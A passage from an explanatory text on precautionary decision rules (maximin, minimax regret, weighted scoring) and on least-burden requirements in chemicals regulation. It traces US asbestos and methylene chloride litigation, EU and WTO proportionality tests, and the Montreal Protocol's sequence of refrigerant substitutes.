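So far the assessor has known roughly what each option would do, but sometimes experts disagree about that, and nobody can say how likely each expert is to be right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson published in 1997. A lake seems to be dying, and the authorities can either add large amounts of iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the iron acetate will save the lake, which will otherwise die. Others think the lake will recover either way, and others think it will die either way. All agree that iron acetate would harm land animals that drink the water, but that this harm would be less serious than the death of the lake. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5.

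| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Under the maximin rule, the authorities choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of doing nothing is −12, which is better than −17, so they do nothing.

The minimax regret rule uses a table of regrets instead. An option's regret in a given scenario is how far it falls short of the best option in that scenario. For instance, if the treatment would have saved the lake, doing nothing scores −12 and the best option scores −5, so doing nothing has a regret of 7.

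| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The authorities now choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, so they add iron acetate.

Replacing the numbers with letters shows what drives each result. Let D be the harm if the lake dies and s the harm from the treatment. The worst outcome is D + s with treatment and D without it. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing however small s is, even if the treatment would inconvenience a single duck, because the lake might die anyway. The largest regret is s with treatment and D − s without it (as long as the treatment does less harm than the death of the lake), so minimax regret favours treatment whenever

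s < D / 2.

With Hansson's numbers, 5 is less than 6. Someone willing to estimate probabilities would treat the lake if D times the chance that treatment saves it was greater than s. In this example, minimax regret therefore gives the same answer as assuming an even chance that the treatment works.

Philosophers and economists disagree about which choice is the precautionary one. Hansson defends maximin on the grounds that taking precautions means avoiding bad outcomes, above all the worst. Adding iron acetate to the lake could lead to a worse outcome than any that could follow from leaving it alone. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people lose by not acting. Under their rule, a measure can be worth taking even when nobody knows whether it will work, if the damage it might prevent is large enough.

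Chisholm and Clarke's position seems closer to why people adopt precaution in the first place, since a rule that rejects a possible remedy merely because it might fail would rule out a good deal of protective action. But under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose the authorities could also move the lake's wildlife elsewhere, at a loss of 8 whatever happens to the lake. The largest regrets are then 9 for iron acetate, 7 for doing nothing and 8 for moving the wildlife. The authorities switch from using iron acetate to doing nothing, although they have learned nothing new about the lake or the treatment. Under maximin, an option that nobody chooses can't have this effect, and here the authorities would move the wildlife. Anyone who uses minimax regret therefore has to be especially careful about who writes the list of options.

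The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts maximin only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable idea of the probabilities, and they must care relatively little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees. The rejected options must have unacceptable possible outcomes, and the outcomes considered must be realistic. Buying insurance fits these conditions well, since the premium is bearable and an uninsured fire may not be. The lake doesn't meet the second condition, because the guaranteed minimum is a dead lake and people care very much about doing better than that. On Gardiner's account, maximin gives no reason to leave this lake untreated.

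The requirement of realism also matters. If the authorities had good grounds to dismiss the opinion that the lake will die anyway, the worst outcomes would be −5 with treatment and −12 without it, and maximin would favour treatment too. Minimax regret requires more information than maximin, which only requires people to rank outcomes from best to worst. Regrets are differences between outcomes, so people have to say how much worse one outcome is than another.

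Chisholm and Clarke also recommended "dual purpose" measures, which do some good even if they fail in their main aim. If adding iron acetate also brought a separate benefit worth more than 5, it would dominate doing nothing, because it would be better under all three opinions. The authorities then wouldn't have to choose between the rules.

### Is this cost-benefit analysis under another name?

A cost-benefit analyst puts a monetary value on each effect of an option, adds up the values and favours the option with the largest net benefit. Weighted scoring is very similar when cost is one of the criteria. The weights imply a price for risk, even if nobody states it. If w is the weight on safety, and the scales cover R units of risk and C units of cost, one unit of risk is worth

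(w / R) ÷ ((1 − w) / C)

units of cost. With a weight of 2/3 and scales of 8 and 6, the workshop owner was valuing a unit of risk at 1.5 units of cost. That is just below the five-thirds at which the substitute becomes worth its price. Adding the other solvent stretched the cost scale to 7 and raised the implied price to 1.75, which is why the substitute won. The owner would have found it easier to notice this if the assessor had asked for a price.

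The two methods differ in where they get the value of each harm or benefit. Cost-benefit analysts usually look for evidence outside the decision, such as how much extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, and they try to use the same value everywhere. This consistency guards against the uneven regulation that Masur and Posner complained about. Weights usually come from the decision-maker or from stakeholders, as they did for solder. They can reflect what affected people care about, including things with no market price, but the same harm may count for much more in one decision than in the next.

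Screening departs further from cost-benefit analysis because it gives some harms priority regardless of the cost of avoiding them. Under REACH, a firm that takes the socio-economic route must show that its chemical has large benefits and no suitable alternative. A cost-benefit analyst would let the firm keep using the chemical if switching cost more than the added safety was worth. Screening protects people whose losses would make little difference to a total, but it can be wasteful near the pass mark, where a tiny difference in hazard outweighs any difference in cost.

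The other difference is the search for options, though this is more a matter of habit than logic. An analyst can calculate the net benefit of a solvent without asking how else to clean metal, whereas an alternatives assessment begins with that question. A cost-benefit analyst could start there too. Of the 20 methods that Jacobs and colleagues reviewed, five used mathematical tools to help people decide. Four of these used multi-criteria analysis, and the fifth, written for the European Commission, used cost-benefit analysis. The sceptic is therefore right about the arithmetic of weighted scoring, but wrong about the screens and the list of options that often come before it.

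### How to check a choice

A reader who receives a finished comparison can test it with a few questions.

- Does the assessor state the weights and the range of each scale, and who chose them? A weight means little without the range, and people who choose weights after seeing the totals can choose the winner.
- Where did each rejected option drop out? If it narrowly failed a pass mark and was excellent otherwise, the assessor should defend the pass mark.
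- How far would a weight have to move before the winner changed? For the workshop, the answer is from 0.67 to 0.69, so ventilation's lead is worth very little.
- Does the winner survive changes in the uncertain data? London and colleagues suggest varying one figure at a time, or trying the lowest and highest realistic value of each.
- Does the winner change if the assessor deletes an option that nobody would choose, or uses another reasonable rule?
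- Why did the runner-up lose? "Its total was lower" isn't a reason. "It leaves three fewer units of risk than ventilation, but we would not pay five units of cost for that" is one, and the workers who breathe the solvent can dispute it.

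## Choosing the least burdensome measure that protects enough

The workshop owner pays for their own choice, but a regulator makes other people pay, so many laws limit how heavy a restriction it may impose. The usual limit is the least-burden rule, which calls for the lightest restriction that protects people enough. The rule has appeared in similar words in American chemicals law, European Union law and world trade law. Yet American judges used it to strike down a ban on asbestos, while trade judges applying a similar rule upheld one.

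### The 1976 clause

The Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress passed in 1976, let the EPA restrict a chemical already on the market if it posed an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. Congress didn't define that phrase. Once the EPA had found such a risk, it had to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". The leading case on the clause is the Fifth Circuit's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a decision of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A footnote to the opinion lists the seven kinds of requirement the EPA could impose:

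1. Ban the chemical, or cap the total amount.
2. Ban or cap particular uses, or uses above a set concentration.
3. Require warnings and instructions.
4. Require manufacturers to keep records and to monitor or test.
5. Ban or regulate a method of commercial use.
6. Ban or regulate a method of disposal.
7. Make manufacturers notify people of the risk and replace or buy back the product.

The court took this order as a ranking from most to least burdensome. That is doubtful, because buying back every product sold could easily cost a manufacturer more than printing a warning. The senator who sponsored the clause simply did not want the EPA to impose one control when a less burdensome one would also work. But the ranking affected the case, because the court told the EPA to start with the least burdensome measure and justify each move to a more burdensome one.

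### The asbestos ban in court

Asbestos is a mineral fibre that resists heat, and people who breathe its dust can develop lung cancer and other fatal diseases. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979. A panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos might cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products, in three stages ending in 1996. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting lives saved in later years, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

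Makers of asbestos products sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban. The judges agreed that the EPA could use the Act against a danger found in many industries. Their main complaint was that the EPA had worked out the effects of a ban and of no further regulation, but of nothing in between. It had considered five versions of the ban, but these differed only in their dates, much as the Forest Service's eight plans in *California v. Block* were variations on one idea. It had rejected warning labels and stricter workplace rules without estimating how many lives they would save or what they would cost.

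The EPA reasoned that if no level of exposure is safe, only a ban removes the risk, so a regulator aiming at zero risk has no lesser measure to consider. The court replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. The EPA had to decide what level of risk above zero was acceptable, and it could impose a ban only after showing that no less burdensome measure would reach that level.

Leaving out the lesser measures also inflated the ban's apparent benefits. The EPA credited its ban on asbestos brakes and similar products with saving 102 lives. Manufacturers argued that stricter controls could cut workers' exposure from these products by as much as 90 per cent. If controls did cut it by that much, all the exposure was at work, and deaths fall in proportion to exposure, then controls alone would save about 92 of those lives and the ban only about ten more.

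The court also set out what each life would cost, using the EPA's own figures:

| Product banned | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost (million dollars) | Cost per life (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

The EPA's totals for the whole ban work out to only $2 to $5 million per life saved. The average is low because the brake ban accounted for more than two-thirds of the lives saved, at a comparatively low cost. A ban limited to brakes would have kept most of the benefit and avoided the most expensive parts of the rule.

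The gasket figure depends heavily on exposure estimates that the EPA inferred from similar kinds of work and added after the public hearings had closed. Without them, the estimated lives saved fall from 32 to fewer than 7, and the cost per life saved rises to between $31 million and $39 million. The court held that the EPA should have let the public challenge the method before using it.

The EPA also made the benefits look too small by counting only the lives it would save by 2000, although a worker who started at twenty would still be at risk more than thirty years after the count ended. It mentioned the later lives as an extra benefit without estimating their number, and the court refused to let it use them as a "trump card". The court also said that the EPA should have discounted each life from the date of the illness instead of the date of exposure. At the EPA's rate of 3 per cent a year,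 a life saved thirty years after exposure counts for 0.41 of a life saved at once. This change would lower the benefits, whereas counting for longer would raise them, and the court left the EPA to work out the net effect.

In a footnote, the judges wrote that Americans could expect more than a dozen deaths from swallowed toothpicks over the same 13 years, more than twice the number the EPA expected to prevent by banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings. The comparison suggests that some of these bans were poor value. Whether they were the least burdensome way to save those lives depends on how well a label or a workplace rule would have protected pipe fitters and roofers, which the comparison doesn't measure.

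### Dangerous substitutes

The EPA had declined to weigh the harm that asbestos substitutes might do, even when the substitutes were known carcinogens. It argued that decisions about a well-known danger shouldn't wait for the risks of every replacement to be fully quantified. The Fifth Circuit answered that "a death is a death", whichever product causes it. Sunstein based his objection to strong precaution on countervailing risks like these.

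The court was tempted to uphold the part of the ban that covered brakes, where it thought the EPA had done its most impressive work. But a study the agency had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers left it unclear whether the substitutes were safe. One of the study's authors testified that extra deaths from skidding would outweigh any gain to health, though the study concluded only that more research was needed.

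The answer probably differed between new and old cars. Manufacturers were already designing brakes for new cars without asbestos, and the court said it might have upheld a ban on asbestos in those brakes if the EPA had first considered lesser measures. A ban limited to new cars would have avoided much of the danger from skidding, because it would have allowed asbestos replacement brakes in older cars, whose braking systems were designed around asbestos.

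The likely substitutes for asbestos water pipe were PVC and ductile iron. The EPA conceded that making either might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos pipe. The court added that the agency had estimated in another proceeding that PVC plants might cause up to twenty deaths a year, while the pipe ban would save only a fraction of a life a year. That comparison overstates the harm from the ban, because the estimate covered the plants' whole output. Only deaths from making the additional PVC pipe would count against the ban, and nobody had estimated those.

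The judges required the EPA to assess a substitute's dangers only after an interested party had produced credible evidence of them, so the agency did not have to seek out and test every substitute. This is a sensible answer to the EPA's worry about delay. Substitutes usually have more data gaps than the chemical they replace, so an agency that had to fill all the gaps first might never act.

The court was stricter about bans on products with no substitute. The EPA argued that a ban would lead companies to invent one, and that it could grant waivers if they failed. The judges accepted that bans can encourage innovation, but they would not let the EPA shift its burden of proof to industry by making users prove a need for a waiver. REACH deliberately places much the same burden on users.

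The court upheld the part of the ban that covered asbestos products nobody was making, importing or processing when the EPA issued the rule in July 1989, as well as new uses of asbestos. These bans cost existing businesses almost nothing, so few people had a reason to propose a less burdensome measure.

### Why the bans stopped

Within a week, environmentalists were claiming that the ruling proved the Act inadequate, according to a trade report that Nakayama (1992) cites. The EPA never reissued the rule. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) recounts that the agency did not try to ban another existing chemical under the Act as it then stood. Many people concluded that if the agency's ten years of work and 45,000-page record couldn't justify banning a carcinogen as notorious as asbestos, nothing would.

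They disagreed about the cause. One explanation is the least-burdensome clause, which made the EPA rule out every lighter measure before it could impose a ban. Another is the duty to weigh costs against benefits, which some of the agency's staff and some environmental groups thought no ban could satisfy in court. Rothschild, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues instead that the agency's own choices and a quarrel within the government were mainly responsible. She draws on archival documents, many of which nobody outside the EPA had seen. The White House's Office of Management and Budget disputed whether the EPA or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) should regulate asbestos. The EPA refused to count all the harms or put a monetary value on the benefits. Rothschild maintains that the information the agency already had would have justified the ban on cost-benefit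 grounds.

The opinion partly supports her. The court criticised the EPA for not estimating benefits it could have estimated, and it spoke well of the case against brakes. But better estimates of the ban's benefits would not have addressed what the judges called their main concern, the EPA's failure to evaluate lesser measures. That would have required estimates for labels and workplace controls as well. The EPA could have tried to produce them, since the court had sent the rule back for further work. But the clause meant that a ban took more analysis to justify, and the EPA decided not to try again, so nobody knows whether a better-prepared ban would have survived.

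### What Congress changed in 2016

Meanwhile, states passed their own laws on chemical harms, more than 1,100 by the 2010s, and manufacturers wanted uniform federal rules that would override them. In Rothschild's account, Democrats accepted wider federal power to override state law, and in return Congress removed costs from the decision about whether a risk is unreasonable. She thinks this was a bad bargain because the change fixed a flaw that had not caused the original failure.

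Congress deleted the words "least burdensome" when it amended the Act. The EPA now first decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If the chemical does, the EPA must restrict it "to the extent necessary" to end that risk. The federal appeals court in New York quoted the amended Act in *Labor Council v. EPA* (2021).

When the EPA chooses the restriction, it does have to consider costs. It must take into account the chemical's benefits and the economic consequences of its rule, including the cost-effectiveness of at least one other regulatory option. Before it bans a use, or restricts it so tightly that the use largely ends, it must also consider, as far as practicable, whether technically and economically feasible alternatives that are better for health or the environment will be available.

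In the workshop, with a risk target of 5, the 1976 clause would have required ventilation, because ventilation reaches the target and costs less than a ban that makes the owner buy the substitute solvent. The amended Act does not require the cheaper measure. But if ventilation is enough, a manufacturer can argue that a ban goes further than necessary. How much difference it made to delete the clause therefore depends on how judges interpret "necessary".

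### The methylene chloride case

People use the solvent methylene chloride to strip paint and clean metal, and its vapour can kill in a closed room. In 2019 the EPA banned it in paint strippers sold to consumers, and *Labor Council v. EPA* left that ban in place. In 2020, according to National Law Review, the agency assessed 53 uses of the solvent and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk to health.

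Under a new administration, the EPA replaced these separate findings in 2022 with a single finding for the chemical as a whole. It also stopped considering workers' protective equipment. Its 2024 rule banned 40 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict limits. National Law Review reports that the rule limits workers' average exposure over eight hours to 2 parts per million in air, whereas OSHA allows 25.

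Manufacturers sued because they thought the rule was too strict, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued because it thought the rule was too weak. In May 2025, after another change of administration, the EPA said it would no longer defend two of its positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, three judges of the court that had decided the asbestos case unanimously struck down the whole rule and the finding of risk behind it. They held that the EPA must judge each use separately and that the existence of a risk doesn't make it unreasonable. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* quotes their ruling that the Act doesn't authorise a "precautionary or lowest possible risk principle". The judges also criticised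 the EPA for basing its short-term exposure limit on a single study of twelve people when other studies were available.

The part of the ruling on the 40 bans is closest to the old clause. The EPA had justified the bans by assuming that firms could not meet its stricter exposure limits. According to National Law Review, the court required substantial evidence that a ban was necessary to end an unreasonable risk the agency had identified. The court also faulted the EPA for not seriously considering feasible alternatives.

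Under the amended Act, the question about alternatives is whether users will be able to get a safer substitute for the banned chemical. In National Law Review's summary of the ruling, "alternatives" means alternatives to the bans, which would include lighter restrictions. An agency could assess one kind of alternative well and neglect the other. Some solvents may have a good substitute and also be safe for workers to handle with better ventilation, and others may have neither option.

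The dispute about protective equipment shows how hard it can be to tell whether a lighter measure is enough. The judges held that the EPA could not ignore respirators and gloves when it had good evidence that workers used them. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit had similarly told the agency to assume that the government would make reasonable efforts to enforce a lesser measure. In the workshop, ventilation leaves a risk of 4 when it is running and 9 when it isn't. If it runs for a share k of the time, the risk left is

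4k + 9(1 − k) = 9 − 5k,

which meets a target of 5 only if k is at least 0.8. A regulator who assumes full compliance will find ventilation adequate, and one who assumes none will think only a ban will do. Neither assumption is as good as an inspection of some workshops. Bans also depend on compliance, but inspectors can usually check what a shop sells more easily than whether its customers keep their fans on.

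The court's reading of "necessary" in *East Fork* restores much of the 1976 clause. The EPA no longer has to evaluate measures one by one, starting with the least burdensome, but it must show why a measure less burdensome than a ban would not be enough. The court struck down the whole rule, including both the bans and the limits on the 13 permitted uses.

### What happened to the new asbestos rule

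The EPA tried again with asbestos in March 2024. The new rule covers only chrysotile, the one type that American firms still imported, with deadlines that vary by use. Within months, most companies had to stop selling brakes that contain it. Chlorine producers, who use it in equipment diaphragms, got at least five years to convert their plants, and some got up to twelve. This rule comes closer than a general ban to what the court wanted in 1991, because the deadlines depend on how hard it is to replace asbestos in each use.

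Industry groups argued that the rule went too far, while unions and health groups argued that it didn't go far enough. According to E&E News' *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*, the judges who heard the case in June 2026 showed little interest in either argument and wanted to know whether any of the challengers had a right to sue.

On 19 November 2026 the judges decided that none of the challengers had shown standing to sue. National Law Review explains that an association suing for its members must produce evidence, by the time of its opening brief, that the rule harms at least one of them. The trade associations had thought the harm was obvious, but the judges replied that "we don't fill in the blanks for petitioners". They also found that the unions and health groups had shown only a general increase in risk. The United States therefore has a ban on asbestos in force, 35 years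 after it lost the first one, but no court has ruled on whether the EPA justified it.

The judges in the asbestos case expressly left open how *East Fork* affects other rules. The parties to *East Fork* had until 30 October to request a rehearing and until 14 December to ask the Supreme Court to review the case. National Law Review's account of the November decision mentions neither request and treats *East Fork* as binding within the circuit. Challenges to the EPA's rules on three other solvents are pending, including one in the same court over perchloroethylene, the dry-cleaning chemical. In the trichloroethylene case, which is in another circuit, the EPA asked for a pause until the end of the year to consider how to respond.

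### Hundreds of comparisons

The methylene chloride rule gives an idea of how much work the 1976 clause would demand. The EPA had identified 53 uses, and the Act lists seven kinds of measure, so a complete comparison would cover

53 × 7 = 371

combinations of a use and a measure. Even this leaves out a good deal. An exposure limit can have any value, and the EPA can apply several measures to the same use. There are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 ways to choose one or more of seven measures, which makes 6,731 possible packages for 53 uses. The amended Act normally gives the agency two years to finish a rule once it has found an unreasonable risk.

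The EPA could set aside many of the combinations at once, because six of the 53 uses posed no unreasonable risk in the 2020 assessment, and a disposal rule would not protect a worker who inhales vapour from an open tank. But the 1991 ruling required the agency to show that the less burdensome measures would all fail. If the EPA had to rule out six lesser measures for each of the 40 banned uses, it would have had to defend 240 rejections.

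A long list of this kind gives challengers many chances to win. If the EPA had an independent 90 per cent chance of persuading a court on each of six rejections, it would persuade the court on all six only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). The true figure would probably be higher, because the chances are not independent and the same evidence about exposure may decide several of them. An agency can still be right about every measure and lose because it documented one badly.

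The EPA could shorten the analysis by estimating the risk that would remain under the strongest realistic package of controls short of a ban. If that package misses the target, every weaker version of it will miss too. The agency would then need one careful estimate for each banned use, or 40 in all, and fewer if it grouped uses with similar exposure. If the package reaches the target, a ban is unnecessary and the agency can look for a less burdensome measure. The method works only if the package is the strongest available, so the EPA would have to publish it early enough for manufacturers to propose a stronger one.

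### Proportionality in the European Union

EU law's general principle of proportionality applies to restrictions of every kind. The Court of Justice set it out in *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on giving certain growth hormones to farm animals. A restriction must be suitable and necessary for its purpose, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to that purpose. If several suitable measures are available, the EU must use the least onerous.

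As written, this is stricter than the American clause, which had no separate test of that last kind. But the EU's legislators have wide discretion over farming, so the court would annul their choice only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". The challengers proposed informing consumers instead of banning the hormones. The court accepted that the EU's Council of Ministers could reasonably think that labels and information wouldn't be enough, and that allowing some of the hormones would require expensive checks. It didn't ask for estimates of what each measure would cost or how many people it would protect.

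*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council had withdrawn permission for it because resistant bacteria might spread from animals to people. The EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health. The court let the Council depart from that advice, provided it gave scientific reasons of comparable quality and did not act on a purely hypothetical risk. The judges described cost-benefit analysis as one form of proportionality, but again looked only for obvious mistakes. The ban was also supported by the fact that farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, although at a higher cost. In the 1991 asbestos case, the lack of information about substitutes had counted against the asbestos ban.

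Under the European Commission's 2000 guidelines on precaution, officials should look for less restrictive measures that protect equally well, such as reducing exposure, tightening controls or setting provisional limits. They should also consider replacing the product with a safer one. A total ban is sometimes disproportionate, but sometimes it is the only possible response. Officials should also examine costs and benefits, with a full economic analysis where appropriate and possible.

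The weakness of the European approach is that a heavy restriction can stay in force even if no one has carefully examined a lighter one. For example, the United States and Canada challenged the EU's hormone ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and won in 1998 because the EU had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment.

### The trade test

The WTO has a separate agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, meaning rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and contaminated food. Under its Article 5.6, a country's measure may not restrict trade more than is required to achieve the level of protection the country has chosen. A footnote sets out what a complaining country has to show. There must be another measure that

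- is reasonably available, given technical and economic feasibility,
- achieves the importing country's chosen level of protection, and
- restricts trade significantly less.

An alternative has to meet all three conditions. A measure that is only slightly better for trade, or much better for trade but slightly less safe, does not qualify.

The complaining country also has to name the alternative. In a case that the WTO's Appellate Body decided in 1999, Japan required exporters to test their fumigation of fruit against codling moth separately for each variety. The United States proposed testing each kind of fruit once. The panel that first heard the dispute was not convinced that this would protect Japan well enough. It instead used its scientific experts' advice to identify another method, measuring how much fumigant each variety absorbed, and ruled against Japan on that basis. The Appellate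 Body reversed this finding because the United States had never proposed that method. Japan still lost most of the case because it lacked sufficient scientific evidence for its rule.

The Appellate Body's 2001 asbestos decision is the best comparison with the American cases, although it applied the WTO's general trade rules instead of Article 5.6. Canada, then a major asbestos exporter, challenged a French ban, arguing that France could let people keep using asbestos under controlled conditions. France had to show that its ban was necessary to protect health, but it could choose its own level of protection, and it had chosen to stop the spread of asbestos-related disease altogether. The Appellate Body held that controlled use was not a real alternative because it would continue the risk that France meant to end.

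Controlled use was also among the lesser measures the EPA dismissed in 1989. The EPA lost partly because it had not calculated what such controls could achieve, whereas France won even though Canada had argued for them at length. The main difference is the level of risk each government could aim for. If a government may aim for zero risk, controls that leave some risk are irrelevant, however cheap they are. American judges told the EPA that it had to accept some risk, so it had to compare the ban with controls.

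### Who should look for the lighter measure

The laws differ in who sets the level of protection, who has to prove something about lesser measures, and how closely judges look:

| Law | Who sets the level of protection | What must someone prove? | How closely do judges look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act of 1976, as read in 1991 | The EPA, but not at zero risk | The EPA: every less burdensome measure would fail | Closely |
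| US Act since 2016, as read in *East Fork* | The EPA, within the court's reading of "unreasonable" | The EPA: a ban is necessary | Closely |
| EU proportionality | EU institutions | The challenger: the measure is manifestly inappropriate | Lightly, where institutions have wide discretion |
| WTO, Article 5.6 | The importing country, even at zero risk | The complaining country: a named alternative meets all three conditions | Closely, but only at the named alternative |

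As with feasible alternatives, the burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence about lighter measures is evenly balanced. Judges will strike down a ban if the regulator has the burden and uphold it if the challenger does. The burden matters more under close review, because the party that has it must support its claim with figures that judges will check.

Each arrangement has a typical mistake. An agency that must rule out every lesser measure may give up on bans altogether, as the EPA did for 25 years. Under the EU's light review, an industry may face a ban when a cheaper rule would have worked as well. Requiring the challenger to name an alternative is a reasonable compromise when the challenger is a manufacturer, because manufacturers know what controls exist and what they cost. It works less well when the challenger is a small firm that can't afford the research, or when the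 best lighter measure would help a competitor more than the challenger.

In 1991 the Fifth Circuit handled the dangers of substitutes well: once a challenger presented credible evidence of them, the agency had to assess it. The court could have treated lesser measures in the same way. The EPA would have estimated the effect of the strongest realistic controls, and manufacturers who knew of something better would have had to describe it and support it with data. In the asbestos case, manufacturers had claimed that controls could cut exposure from brakes by up to 90 per cent. The EPA would have had to test that claim and decide whether the risk to people the controls left unprotected justified a ban.

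## Acting before the comparison is complete, and revising

The EPA spent ten years on its case against asbestos while workers continued to breathe the dust. A decision-maker who can't wait that long can act on whatever ranking of the alternatives the present evidence supports and arrange to correct it later. Article 5.7 of the WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, for example, lets a country that lacks the evidence for a proper risk assessment restrict a product provisionally, provided that it looks for the missing evidence and reviews the restriction within a reasonable time.

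A provisional choice needs something that makes people return to it. Permissions can expire, as they do under REACH. A phase-out date gives users of a second-best substitute a fixed time to find a better one. A scheduled review makes officials look at new evidence even when nobody is complaining. If officials miss the date and the permission lapses, the firm has to stop, whereas firms were free to carry on while the EU was slow to decide on lead chromate and chromium trioxide.

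### What it is worth to be able to switch back

Suppose the workshop owner can use a well-studied solvent that leaves a risk of 5 units a year, or a new one that is probably safer. The new solvent has an 80 per cent chance of leaving a risk of 2 units a year and a 20 per cent chance of leaving 12. Over ten years, the well-studied solvent leaves 50 units. The new one leaves 40 on average if the owner can never switch back. If the owner learns from a review after two years which risk the new solvent leaves, and can switch back if it is 12, the average falls to 28.8.

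The workshop could also choose a sealed machine that would leave 3.5 units a year but commit it for all ten years. The machine has a lower average risk than the new solvent, which starts at 4 a year, but its total is 35 compared with the solvent's 28.8, because the owner can't act on anything they learn.

In general, being able to switch back saves, on average,

p × (b − k) × (N − T − L),

where p is the chance that the new option is bad, b is its yearly harm if so, and k is the yearly harm of the option to fall back on. N is the number of years the choice covers, T is how long people take to detect the problem and switch, and L is how long the harm continues after they do. In the example, L is 0 and the saving is 0.2 × 7 × 8 = 11.2 units, before any cost of switching. If T and L together use up all ten years, the saving is zero.

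### From CFCs to HFCs

For almost forty years, governments have used one treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to revise their choice of refrigerants, solvents and spray propellants. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from about 1930 as a safer substitute for refrigerants that burned or poisoned people. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight releases their chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Protocol in September 1987, shortly before researchers released the aircraft measurements that firmly linked the hole to chlorine.

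The first agreement only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1990 the parties decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. By then industry had substitutes, but each still had a fault.

| Gas | Main improvement | Harm that remained |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Doesn't burn or poison people | Destroys ozone and strongly warms the climate |
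| HCFC-22 | Does about a twentieth of the damage to ozone | Still destroys some ozone, and warms the climate |
| HFC-134a | Doesn't destroy ozone | Warms the climate 1,430 times as much as carbon dioxide, kilogram for kilogram |
| HFO-1234yf | Breaks down within days, so causes little warming | Forms trifluoroacetic acid, which is extremely persistent |

Some uses skipped steps. Cars went straight from CFC-12 to HFC-134a in the 1990s and later to HFO-1234yf, as SlashGear's *The 'Climate-Friendly' Refrigerant In Your Car's AC May Not Be So Friendly* recounts. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) such as HCFC-22 were more important in cooling buildings. Some users abandoned this family of chemicals altogether. Many electronics factories, for example, stopped washing circuit boards with CFCs because engineers had found ways to solder that left nothing to wash off.

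Accepting HCFCs was reasonable. The Protocol rates the ozone damage from a kilogram of HCFC-22 at 0.055, with CFC-12 at 1. If a country had kept using CFC-12 for one more year while it looked for a harmless gas, it would have had to use that gas for about 17 years to make up for not switching to HCFC-22 immediately (0.945 ÷ 0.055). The parties also knew what they were accepting, since they called HCFCs "transitional substances" in 1990 and gave them a phase-out date in 1992. According to Perfil's *Qué es el Protocolo de Montreal*, the phase-out should be complete by 2030 in developed countries and 2040 in developing ones.

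The parties handled hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) less well. Scientists already knew that these were greenhouse gases, and governments listed them in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. But the Montreal Protocol set no end date for them, and their use grew for two decades. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties agreed to cut HFC consumption. The agreed cut is 80 per cent by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The parties could have set a schedule for cutting HFCs when they first relied on them, as they had with HCFCs.

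### Who can reopen the choice

The Protocol requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years. Three expert panels advise them: one on atmospheric science, one on environmental effects, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). TEAP's committees include engineers from the industries concerned, who report what works in each use and what it costs. TEAP's *Decision XXVII/4 Task Force Report* (2016), published in March, seven months before the Kigali meeting, gave further information on substitutes.

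TEAP advises governments, which make the choice. In a meeting record published by UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, panel member Woodcock stressed that TEAP's advice was always "policy-neutral". He added that regulators' decisions and delays affect which alternatives become available. A panel that reports only what is feasible today can therefore underestimate what a deadline would make feasible. Because the members know the industry, they may also share its interests, which is a good reason to leave the decision to governments.

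The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for a gas already on the list by a decision that binds all of them. If they can't agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. They brought the CFC phase-out dates forward this way. Adding a new group of gases takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By September 2026, 174 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026).

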